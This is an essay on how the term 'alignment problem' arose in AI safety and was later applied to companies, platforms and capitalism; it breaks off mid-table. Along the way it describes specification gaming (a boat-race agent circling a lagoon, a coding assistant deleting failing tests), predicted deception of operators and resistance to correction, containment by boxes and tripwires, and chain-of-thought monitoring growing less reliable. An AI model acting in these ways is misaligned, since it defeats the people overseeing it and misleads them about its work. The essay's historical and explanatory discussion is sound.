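# Calling misaligned institutions an "alignment problem": has it helped or hurt AI safety?

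## What "alignment problem" first meant in AI

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them, or goals that would be good for people. Researchers began to use the name around 2014. It has since become a common label for much of AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI and has historically concentrated on advanced systems and catastrophe. In 2020 Brian Christian published a book titled *The Alignment Problem*. Writers now also apply the phrase to companies, social media platforms, markets, bureaucracies and whole professions whose targets differ from what people want of them. Whether this wider usage has helped or hurt AI safety depends partly on what the phrase meant before it spread, and the people who adopted it in 2014 already meant different things by it.

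### From Wiener's warning to the "control problem"

The worry is much older than the term "alignment problem". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always stay under human command. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

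Such machines are also fast, so people may work out what a machine is doing only after it has finished, much as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt in time, we must first make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Both conditions matter, because a wrong purpose does little harm if the machine's owner can soon switch it off.

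Wiener took some illustrations from folklore, such as the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom will not stop carrying water, and others from war and business. A machine that learned from war games with badly chosen scoring rules might win on points but sacrifice national survival. A bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity might bankrupt its owner before he learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. The number of bottles is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal of a profitable business. More bottles mean more profit, up to a point. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it.

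Wiener applied the point beyond machines. He thought the same sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales. His closing example was science, a process so slow that an individual scientist sees only a small stretch of it and can only partly check whether it serves human ends. So Wiener had already extended the problem from machines to institutions in 1960, though in science the person is faster than the process, rather than slower as with a machine.

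Four decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) called the goal "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined the term as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition concerns outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that it implied no particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a reader who recalls that the word "friendly" confused people because its technical meaning differed from its ordinary one.

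The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the term "the control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, an article that rejects Bostrom's fears, quotes his definition: "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". A superintelligence is an intellect that outdoes the best human brains in practically every field.

Bostrom explained the problem with an idea from economics, the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, such as an employee or contractor, to serve your interests rather than their own. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a project to build a superintelligence has two such problems. The financial backers must get the engineers to serve the backers' interests, which is ordinary management. The developers must then get the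 AI to serve the developers' interests, which Bostrom considered a unique and exceptionally hard version of the problem. Bostrom thus compared a human organisation with an AI system in one of the field's founding books, but mainly to show how they differ.

The remedies differ. An employer can watch how an employee behaves over time, but *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, reports that Bostrom did not think this would be enough for a superintelligence. The notes list two other approaches. Developers can limit what the AI is able to do by sealing it off from the outside world, restricting its information, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary in a test it does not know about. They can also shape what it wants. "Control problem" covered both approaches, and the people who replaced the term disagreed about whether the new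 one should.

### Who proposed "alignment", and what they meant by it

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote of a "value alignment problem" in a comment for an online debate about "the myth of AI". He gave two reasons for concern. An AI system's objective may not match human values, which are hard to define, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

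The comment also explained why a small omission in an objective can do great damage. If a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can affect, an optimiser will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. In Wiener's factory, the objective includes output but leaves out other variables, such as the size of the inventory. Russell connected this to Wiener in a set of slides that place the 1960 warning next to King Midas under the heading "value misalignment".

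Accounts of how the word passed between Russell and MIRI rely on people's memories. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later recalled that both parties wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" and disliked "the control problem", and that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. Bensinger told readers to treat his account with caution. His colleague Nate Soares had skimmed it and thought it did not quite match his own recollections, though it was maybe "better than nothing". Another person reported asking Russell at an event and being told that he had not coined the name. The dates are more certain. According to a later comment from MIRI's side, drafts of its research plan still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, and used "aligned AI" by November 20. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished plan on December 23.

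In 1976, the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt were already writing about "aligning actions", such as apologies and excuses, by which people repair a gap between what they did and what their culture expects. Language Log cites their paper and says this is "exactly" what AI researchers now mean. That seems too strong, since an apology restores good relations after a lapse, while AI researchers want to choose a system's goals before it acts. There is also no sign that Yudkowsky or Russell knew the paper. But the word had already been applied to human conduct and social norms, which may have made it feel natural to apply it to institutions later.

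By Bensinger's account, Russell and MIRI found out only gradually that they had understood "Friendly AI" differently and that the split had carried over to the new word. Russell was concerned with the machine's own goals. In an essay for Edge, he noted that AI had followed economics and statistics in treating the goal as supplied from outside, so that when a perfect optimiser does something idiotic, researchers blame the goal rather than the system. He wanted machines that learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee each morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. It should also stay very unsure about human values and averse to risk, so that it would ask people at length what they want before taking any serious action. On this view, an aligned machine has good goals and defers to humans about what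 those goals are.

MIRI's usage was wider, at least in its most explicit statement. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defined the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This covers any technical work that contributes to the outcome, which Bensinger recalled included boxes and limits on capability. Yudkowsky credited Russell with "value alignment problem" but used it for the main subproblem. He explained the new word "alignment" by comparing AI to a rocket, which you still have to point somewhere once you have built it. "Control problem" sounded to him as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", arguing that engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety for bridges that stay up.

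The documents only partly support this contrast. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the plan MIRI released that December, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition is about goals, so it is closer to Russell's than Bensinger's summary suggests. Yudkowsky's page dates from March 2015, but he revised it as late as January 2017, so its wording may reflect a position MIRI reached some time after it adopted the word.

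### A narrower meaning, 2016 to 2018

Between December 2014 and July 2016, MIRI changed the beneficiary in its definition from humanity to whoever runs the machine. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second research plan on July 27, 2016, this one about machine learning, the family of methods in which a system learns from data or trial and error. In that plan, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to ensure that a system's behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators". The change was partial, because they also wanted systems that pose no risk to society at large. Their opening example was an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The operators would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but would reject one that filled the world with robotic laboratories and wrecked the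 biosphere.

Bensinger attributed the shift to strategy. MIRI had come to think that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out humanity's ideal values first, so the urgent task was to make a powerful system do one limited thing without side effects. The test case that MIRI people liked was getting an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, without doing anything else strange.

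Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defined alignment more narrowly. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition is about motive. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition leaves out the question of what is right. It also leaves out the secure box, which copes with an AI that has the wrong preferences but does nothing to correct them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment", which is now the usual way to mark the distinction.

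Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for software to try to do something, and one cannot simply infer its motive from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans try to maximise that. Christiano acknowledged that others used the word more broadly. He later wrote that he had adopted it in 2017, after an email exchange in which people at MIRI suggested it for Bostrom's problem of the developer and the AI, and that he thought he had misunderstood what they meant. Much of the field's confusion over the term may stem from that exchange.

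One critic immediately raised an objection that anticipates the argument over institutions. If alignment covers only motive, the critic replied, everything else becomes a matter of "competence" and starts to look less important. That includes problems the critic thought urgent, such as how people can come to understand their own values and protect them from manipulation by AI. On this view, using the definition meant accepting Christiano's priorities. Christiano had drawn the boundary narrowly because he thought the problems outside it were less pressing and probably needed quite different techniques. The two sides disagreed about what deserved attention first, and both saw that the choice of what to call "alignment" would influence the answer.

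Usage had not settled by the end of that year. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addressed how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Its definition required an agent both to understand those intentions and to achieve them robustly, which the buyer of apples does not do. In a December survey, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition and listed Christiano's as one of the simplest to have gained ground. Complaints that the term carries too many meanings therefore had some basis before anyone extended it to corporations.

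### Why advanced AI looked like a special danger

Proxies go wrong everywhere, but early researchers treated AI as more than another instance of the problem, partly because a highly capable system has so many ways to pursue a goal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to forbid. A system with general intelligence, able to plan in every field where humans plan, would have far more such shortcuts available.

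Greater ability can make the result worse. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play a video game from the score. If it discovers a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game its programmers intended. A weaker learner would never have found the glitch, so it would have kept playing properly.

A system that can model its makers poses a further difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have reasons to acquire the resources humanity now uses, deceive its operators, and resist changes to its design. It would have these reasons even without malice or a lust for power. Taylor and colleagues explained that programmers who learn a system has the wrong objective will want to repair it. A system that understands this has an incentive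 to hide the fault, because its present objective is unlikely to be met once it has a different one. Good behavior in a test is then weak evidence that the system will behave well elsewhere. These writers feared loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

*Superintelligence 13* collects several objections from early doubters. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little thought to cutting off an AI's electricity, at the power station if necessary. The economist Robin Hanson argued that we trust our neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace, whatever our neighbours' values, and that the same could hold for AIs. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would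 change the algorithm.

Kelly's observation no longer holds, because developers now observe misalignment in AI systems as well as predict it. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described an early case in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game from its score. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without completing the course. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites their report as an example of the undesired behaviour that researchers want to avoid. The case supports the prediction that a system will pursue its assigned target further than its operators would want. It isn't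 evidence for or against the prediction that a system will hide its faults from the people who could correct it, because a program that has learned only a boat race has no information about those people.

### Three senses, and four ways to judge the widest one

This history produced two meanings of "alignment problem" that concern AI, and later usage added a third that need not. In the narrow sense, the problem is to get an AI system to try to do what its designers or operators intend. A coding assistant fails in this sense if it knows that its user wants working software but deletes the failing tests to make the program look finished. In the broad AI sense, the problem is to get good outcomes from powerful AI systems by any technical means, including the choice of goals. An AI that faithfully helps a general carry out a coup is aligned only in the narrow sense.

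The institutional sense covers any organisation, market, platform or metric whose target conflicts with what people want from it. A video site that maximises viewing time its users later regret has this kind of alignment problem, and would have it even if human editors picked every clip. Wiener's bottle factory is a borderline case because the fault is in a program, but any factory manager with a bonus for output could reproduce it.

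Any claim that the institutional sense has helped or hurt AI safety is about at least one of four effects, one of which is public understanding. A familiar example such as the video site may give people an accurate first idea of how a system can do as it is told and still cause harm, or it may leave them thinking that "alignment problem" is a new name for corporate greed.

Extending "alignment problem" to institutions could also affect AI safety's relationship with AI ethics, the field that studies bias, accountability, labour and power in AI systems already in use. A shared vocabulary could help the two fields work together or give them another thing to argue about. In research, the wider meaning is useful if it leads to methods or findings that economists and sociologists did not already have. A likely place to look for these is systemic risk, the harm that arises from interactions among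 many AI systems, people and institutions even if no single system misbehaves.

The last effect is on attention to the risks specific to advanced AI, above all loss of control. Work on misaligned institutions may take money, research time and political effort away from these risks. This possible harm is the hardest to measure, because those resources may instead come from people who would never have worked on AI at all.

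## How the phrase came to be applied to companies, platforms and bureaucracies

The institutional sense of "alignment problem" combines the idea that companies and markets resemble an AI pursuing one goal without restraint with the word "alignment", which Russell and MIRI had chosen for machines. Two of the best-known versions of the comparison came from writers who never used the phrase "alignment problem", and some of the people who first applied the word to social media had no objection to companies. Readers can date these steps from published texts, and often tell what the writer wanted, if they check for the word separately from the idea.

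### Corporations as runaway AI, December 2017

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) asked why technologists feared superintelligent AI. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and improves itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they already ran organisations like it. A start-up also hopes to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and gain a monopoly.

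His main idea was "insight", psychologists' term for the ability to recognise one's own condition. He had found it odd that an AI could be clever enough to conquer the planet yet unable to ask whether that was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He saw a second likeness in the lack of outside control. AI forecasters assume that nobody will be able to switch the machine off, and internet companies had grown up with almost no regulation.

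Chiang used the word "aligned" twice, once about AI and once about companies, but he did not say that companies had an alignment problem. He mentioned proposals to build "friendly" AI with goals aligned with human goals, and he found them ironic in a society that had done nothing to ensure that Facebook's and Amazon's goals were "aligned with the public good".

He made the comparison to cast doubt on the fear. He accepted that the fear was sincere and not a deliberate distraction, pointing out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from a distraction, was fairly complacent about AI. But he thought the fear reflected "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". He himself worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which avoided antitrust action because they did not raise prices for consumers.

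This explains why some people might believe in dangerous AI, but not whether they are right. People who judge others by themselves may still be correct about them. Chiang also gave a direct reason not to worry: the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go, were useless for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. That argument relied on the technology of 2017 and carries little weight now. The blogger Scott Alexander soon replied that the comparison itself was faulty.

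Later that month another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, gave a talk called *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs and said that artificial intelligence had arrived no later than 1844, when Britain let anyone register a company for a fee and so create a legal person that could outlive its founders. Asked by an audience member whether he meant this literally or figuratively, Stross answered, "Almost literally." He explained that a company is a group of people in a box who turn inputs into outputs by following rules, and that it makes little difference whether a person or a program follows them.

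Stross drew on the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about an AI that can improve itself but cannot change its goal of making paperclips, and so tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into them. He argued that every company has an open goal, such as making cars or beer, and a hidden goal of earning revenue. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the open goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. His example was the car industry, which needed roads, fuel and favourable laws, lobbied for them, and became part of a system in which accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year.

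Like Chiang, Stross did not expect a superintelligence, and he called belief in one a warmed-over Christian heresy. But he argued that if corporations are slow AIs, we should be able to predict from their history how faster ones will behave and how well we will control them. Governments restrain companies with regulators, but he said regulators fail in two ways. Industries capture them, because the people who understand an industry mostly come from it, and they act too slowly. European rules on website cookies, for example, took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Stross expected software to make both failures worse, and he listed four products to worry about: propaganda aimed at individual voters, cheap fake video (which has since arrived), apps that learn to be addictive by watching the user's face, and location apps that reward mob violence.

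Stross did not use "alignment" in any form. A Boing Boing post that same month also conflated Stross's argument with Chiang's, grouping both writers with the post's own author as people who think technology executives project fears of their own businesses onto computers. That is Chiang's thesis. Stross had made the milder claim that Musk's alarm was "curiously mirror blind", and had spent about the last third of the talk on what AI would do next.

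### Social media feeds as misaligned systems

The term "alignment" came to be applied to companies through the example of the recommender system, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asked what such a system would do if its designers told it to maximise clicks. He answered that it could get more clicks by changing users than by showing them things they already like. Predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on, and users with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote that the consequences included the resurgence of fascism. The passage describes a runaway optimiser inside an ordinary product, but it doesn't use the word "alignment".

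In 2021, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked whether anyone had evidence for Russell's claim. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but questioned whether the systems then in use did. Changing a person is hard, and any gain from doing so might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel is also different from changing what that person wants.

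Whether software benefits from making its users more predictable depends on how a company trains it. Software that ranks each item only by the chance of an immediate click doesn't benefit, but software trained on rewards over a long period might. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, includes Christian's account of Facebook's move from the first kind of training to the second. Facebook had sent whichever notification the user was most likely to tap, which annoyed some people so much that they turned notifications off. It then adopted reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward over many steps, so that losing a user six notifications later counted against the current choice. DeepMind had used the same type of network to play Atari games, and Christian compared Facebook's users to the game being played.

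Calling such a feed misaligned also changes whose wishes count. MIRI's 2016 definition referred to the interests of the operators, and Christiano's to what the operator wants. A feed's operator is the company, so a feed that delivers the engagement the company wants is aligned in this narrow sense and misaligned only with its users or society. People who called feeds misaligned had therefore dropped the operator from the definition, usually without saying so, which made it easy to call the company misaligned as well.

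In a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post, Vendrov and Nixon explicitly made users, not the operator, the people recommender systems should be aligned with. They defined alignment work as anything that brings widely used recommenders closer to "user values", meaning what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They saw better feeds as partly an end in themselves, but their strongest argument was that improving feeds would be practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Both problems require systems that learn from imperfect human feedback, explain themselves and withstand attack. Feeds already have billions of users and face attacks from intelligence agencies, so researchers would quickly find out which ideas fail.

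They also tried to estimate the benefits. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time per year. If better feeds made that time 1% more worthwhile, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that solving the alignment problem for feeds would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem for AGI. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the figures meant anything. The essay also warned that the project could backfire if well-behaved feeds led people to hand more decisions to AI and the techniques then stopped working as systems became more capable.

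In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". The evidence has since improved, more for some claims than for others. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a Berkeley team that included Russell found that some recommender algorithms shift users' preferences, beliefs and moods, and proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that do so less. The study used simulated users, so it is stronger evidence that recommenders can cause these shifts than that they have done so.

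The best evidence from real users concerns which posts a feed amplifies, not whether it changes what people want, which was Russell's more alarming claim. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers surveyed each person on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one assembled by X's algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, probably because people reply to things that anger them and the algorithm counts a reply as interest. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a commercial product, with engagement as the proxy.

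### Christian's book and the people it brought together

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) did more than any other text to bring the phrase to general readers. Christian had begun the book in 2016, when, he told Wiblin, he saw two groups "really colliding". One had read Bostrom and worried about superintelligence, while the other had read Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and worried about unfair algorithms. He suspected that both were working on the same project of getting machine-learning systems to do what we want, whether the system was a six-variable formula for parole recommendations or a huge language model. He interviewed about 100 people, and roughly half of those he raised the idea with agreed.

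The book therefore applies "the alignment problem" to software already in use. Its cases include résumé-screening programs that were biased by gender, and risk scores for bail and parole that appeared to treat Black and white defendants differently. It also covers word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Because doctors in that text are more often men and nurses more often women, the numbers reproduce the stereotype, and so does any program that relies on them. Engineers can remove the bias from chosen words, but one corrected system rated "grandmothered in" as just as appropriate as "grandfathered in". Someone must also decide which words should be neutral, and this can be hard to settle for a word like "rabbi", which has a gender in some branches of Judaism and not in others.

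All of these are AI systems, so the book's main cases extend the broad AI sense to fairness but don't reach the institutional sense. Christian went further in the interview, saying that climate change and inequality "are, as far as I'm concerned, alignment problems". He said societies had chosen a formal target, such as quarterly profit or GDP per head, that tracked what people cared about for a while, but the variables it left out had then grown out of control. This is Russell's argument about the *n* − *k* neglected variables, with sea level as one of them. Christian recalled making the point in 2014 to Russell, one of the people who introduced the name. If his memory is right, the institutional sense is as old as the name.

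Wiblin immediately objected that climate change was analogous to the AI problem but not the same. He said everyone had known for years that maximising profit harms the climate, and that the harm continues because some groups benefit from it and win the political fight, not because nobody knows how to specify a better goal. Christian first replied that the two were "maybe more than analogous", then conceded that Wiblin's point was fair. He added that advanced AI would also arrive in a world of rival groups racing each other, so political conflict would remain a problem there too. He also hoped that methods from AI research might help with policy. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. Christian suggested that people might compare two possible societies in the same way, and work backwards from their choices to what policy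 should aim for.

Readers from both groups praised the book. Its web page quotes Russell, O'Neil and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021) quotes Klein, then a *New York Times* columnist, calling it the best book he had read on "the key technical and moral questions of A.I." Russell founded CHAI and Christian was an affiliate, so the most popular widening of the phrase came from within the circle that had introduced it. Hamilton's *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* reports that the *New York Times* later named it among the five best books on AI and that the US National Academies gave Christian a science communication award in 2022.

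A *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor is more useful evidence than the praise on an author's page. The reviewer, who already feared that AI could subjugate humanity, expected a book about existing AI to miss the scale of that danger, but was won over because Christian discussed present failures in a way that nudged readers to wonder whether they were signs of a larger problem. The review recommends the book as an introduction to AI risk for almost anyone, though this is an informed guess about newcomers, since the reviewer already knew the subject.

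### The comparison and the word combined

Tim O'Reilly, who founded a publishing company for programmers, endorsed Christian's book as "Essential". In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) combined the phrase "alignment problem" with the comparison between companies and AI. He introduced the problem in its usual sense, with King Midas and the paperclip maximiser, and quoted a recent statement by more than 350 business and technical leaders on the risk of extinction from AI. He then cited Stross's "slow AIs" and wrote that "we have already created a race of paperclip maximizers", meaning companies that society had ordered to increase profits and shareholder value.

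AI companies promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person can check and overrule the machine. O'Reilly argued that this safeguard fails in corporations, which already have executives and boards in that role. Shareholders pay them in stock options, so they are rewarded for the same thing as the corporation they oversee. He thought that rules about environmental and social goals had little effect because the main objective stayed in place. His example of resistance to oversight was Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its opioid OxyContin.

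Chiang had used the comparison to turn attention away from AI, but O'Reilly used it to argue for regulating AI immediately. He wanted governments to register AI models above a certain power, as they register companies, and to require regular disclosures similar to financial accounts. He criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for suggesting that regulation should apply only to more powerful future models.

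O'Reilly's weakest claim is that AI systems "will inherit" the objectives of the corporations that own them. A resemblance between corporations and AI systems is not evidence that the systems take on the corporations' goals. Profit does affect what companies train a model for and when they release it, but O'Reilly did not address whether the model itself would then come to pursue profit.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the phrase to past wars. *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with Christian's book, quotes Harari's *Nexus* (2024): "Both Napoleon and George W Bush fell victim to the alignment problem." Their military aims did not serve the long-term interests of their countries. Harari was following the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a victory is worth only as much as the political purpose it serves. Harari then turned to social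 media companies, whose pursuit of user engagement he considered just as short-sighted.

*Nexus* also likens digital networks to bureaucracies, with more control than any earlier bureaucracy had, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Harari also kept the AI meaning. A review in the Deccan Herald presents the alignment problem in the book as a danger of computers, and illustrates it with the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona because its software had no category for a person pushing a bicycle, an example Christian had already used. But a phrase that covers both this car and Napoleon has lost its connection with machines. It now means roughly that someone achieved a goal that did not serve a larger one, a point Clausewitz made without the phrase.

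People have also compared institutions to AI without using the word "alignment", and sometimes without alarm. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no individual can. Weyl meant this largely as praise. He described how Japanese manufacturers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that each could improve one step of it. In his view, institutions work because the people inside them supply constant feedback, and engineers make AI dangerous when they design it as something separate from people. The report of the talk does not mention alignment. Stross and O'Reilly describe companies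 as paperclip maximisers, while Weyl sees them as models of good design, so the comparison alone is a poor guide to how frightened of AI to be.

The order of the comparison also affects which problem gets discussed. O'Reilly started from the AI problem and offered corporations as an example of it. A Substack essay, *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, instead calls AI alignment "just a special case of the larger alignment problem" that is part of the structure of capitalism. It says that AI alignment is important but that it will not try to grapple with it. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, a commenter in *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* used the comparison to describe a risk that only advanced AI would create. The commenter granted that we may already live with "a misaligned superhuman optimizer", but argued that capitalism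 has so far been made of humans, and that if AI replaced them, there might be no market for human labour and no reason for the system to keep people fed.

### How common the wider usage is

No one appears to have published a count of how often people use "alignment problem" for institutions, or of how its share of all uses has changed. A simple search of a large text collection would give a poor estimate. It would miss Chiang and Stross, who made the comparison without the phrase, and it would include every mention of Christian's title and biologists' writing about matching up DNA sequences. For a reliable count, people would need to read a sample of passages from each year and sort them by meaning. Without one, the texts show that the usage existed by a certain date and that prominent writers adopted it, but not how common it is.

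They also contain almost nothing about effects on readers. O'Reilly plainly hoped that people who recognised the problem in corporations would take AI governance more seriously. Some may instead have decided that the problem is not urgent because it is not new. Only experiments or surveys could distinguish between these reactions.

### From doubting the danger to blaming capitalism for it

By 2026 writers criticising the economy could assume that their readers had heard of AI alignment. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's "like" button, set "economic alignment" beside "technical alignment" in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026). He called the technical kind critical, but argued that if AI does what we ask, we will ask it for whatever the economy rewards. He also wrote that corporations have been "reward hacking" since the Gilded Age of the late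 nineteenth century, borrowing AI researchers' term for a system that collects its reward without doing the intended task, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did. His remedies were political and had little to do with AI. They included participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money, and he runs a non-profit that promotes such schemes. In the same month 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, complained of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' aims and those of their profession.

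In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) agreed with other critics that flaws in political and economic systems are the main influence on how companies develop and use AI. For that reason, they thought it important to discuss the technology and the system separately. A model that mixes up facts has a different kind of fault from a market that rewards the model's owner for releasing it anyway. Calling both "misalignment" makes it harder to say which one a proposal would fix.

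In November 2026 the media scholar Nick Couldry applied the word "misalignment" to both AI and capitalism. Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) opens with two resignations that September, of a safety officer at OpenAI and a developer at Anthropic, each of whom thought their company was not taking the risk to human survival seriously. "Those fears were not hype," Couldry wrote. He took his technical case from a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had warned that AI systems might soon direct their own improvement, which could put their development beyond human control. Pachocki also reported that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), was becoming less reliable.

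Couldry thought this was reason enough to stop developing such systems. Pachocki had proposed only to pace the work, arguing that self-improving AI was the only way to stay at the frontier. Couldry saw a company that could describe the danger so clearly and still go ahead as a symptom of the disease of capitalism. He wrote that the "deeper misalignment problem" is the conflict between technology that always serves profit and a tolerable life for human beings. Beyond the risk of extinction, the essay accuses AI companies of preying on human life by taking what people have written and made as training material. This is also a theme of his book *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), which Polity scheduled for the end of that month.

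Nine years earlier, Chiang had blamed the same industry and economic system but reached nearly the opposite view of the danger. He thought technologists imagined a ruthless superintelligence because they were ruthless capitalists, so their fear reflected their own outlook, not the nature of AI. Couldry believed the technologists, and argued that capitalism creates a real danger by pushing companies to build systems that they admit they may not be able to control. Accordingly, Chiang asked companies to behave better without abandoning capitalism, while Couldry wanted the work to stop.

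Couldry's argument is strongest in explaining how competition for customers and investors leads a firm to publish a warning and keep building. It explains much less about why a model's written reasoning should stop being a reliable guide to what the model is doing. A government laboratory with no shareholders could run into the same difficulty, and ending the race would give researchers more time to work on it but would not show them how to solve it. Couldry partly allows for this, since he counts national competition and "abstract efficiency", along with corporate profit, among the ends that distort AI. The headline is cruder than the essay. It calls capitalism the "real" misalignment problem, so people who read no further may conclude that the technical problem is not real, which is what Chiang had thought and Couldry denied.

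## Where an institution resembles an advanced AI system and where it does not

Chiang and Couldry both compared AI with capitalism but drew opposite conclusions about whether to fear AI, and the comparison cannot support both. A company and an AI system each pursue a measurable target on someone else's behalf, and each can hit the target and still do harm. They differ in how forcefully they can pursue the target and in what stops them.

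### The same curve, followed for different distances

Suppose a call centre puts effort *x* into answering more calls per hour. Let its measured output be √*x*, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Let the true value to callers be √*x* − *x*/20, where *x*/20 is the harm done as staff hurry people off the line, which grows with effort. The numbers are illustrative.

| Optimisation effort (*x*) | Measured output (√*x*) | True value (√*x* − *x*/20) |
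|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 |
| 900 | 30 | −15 |

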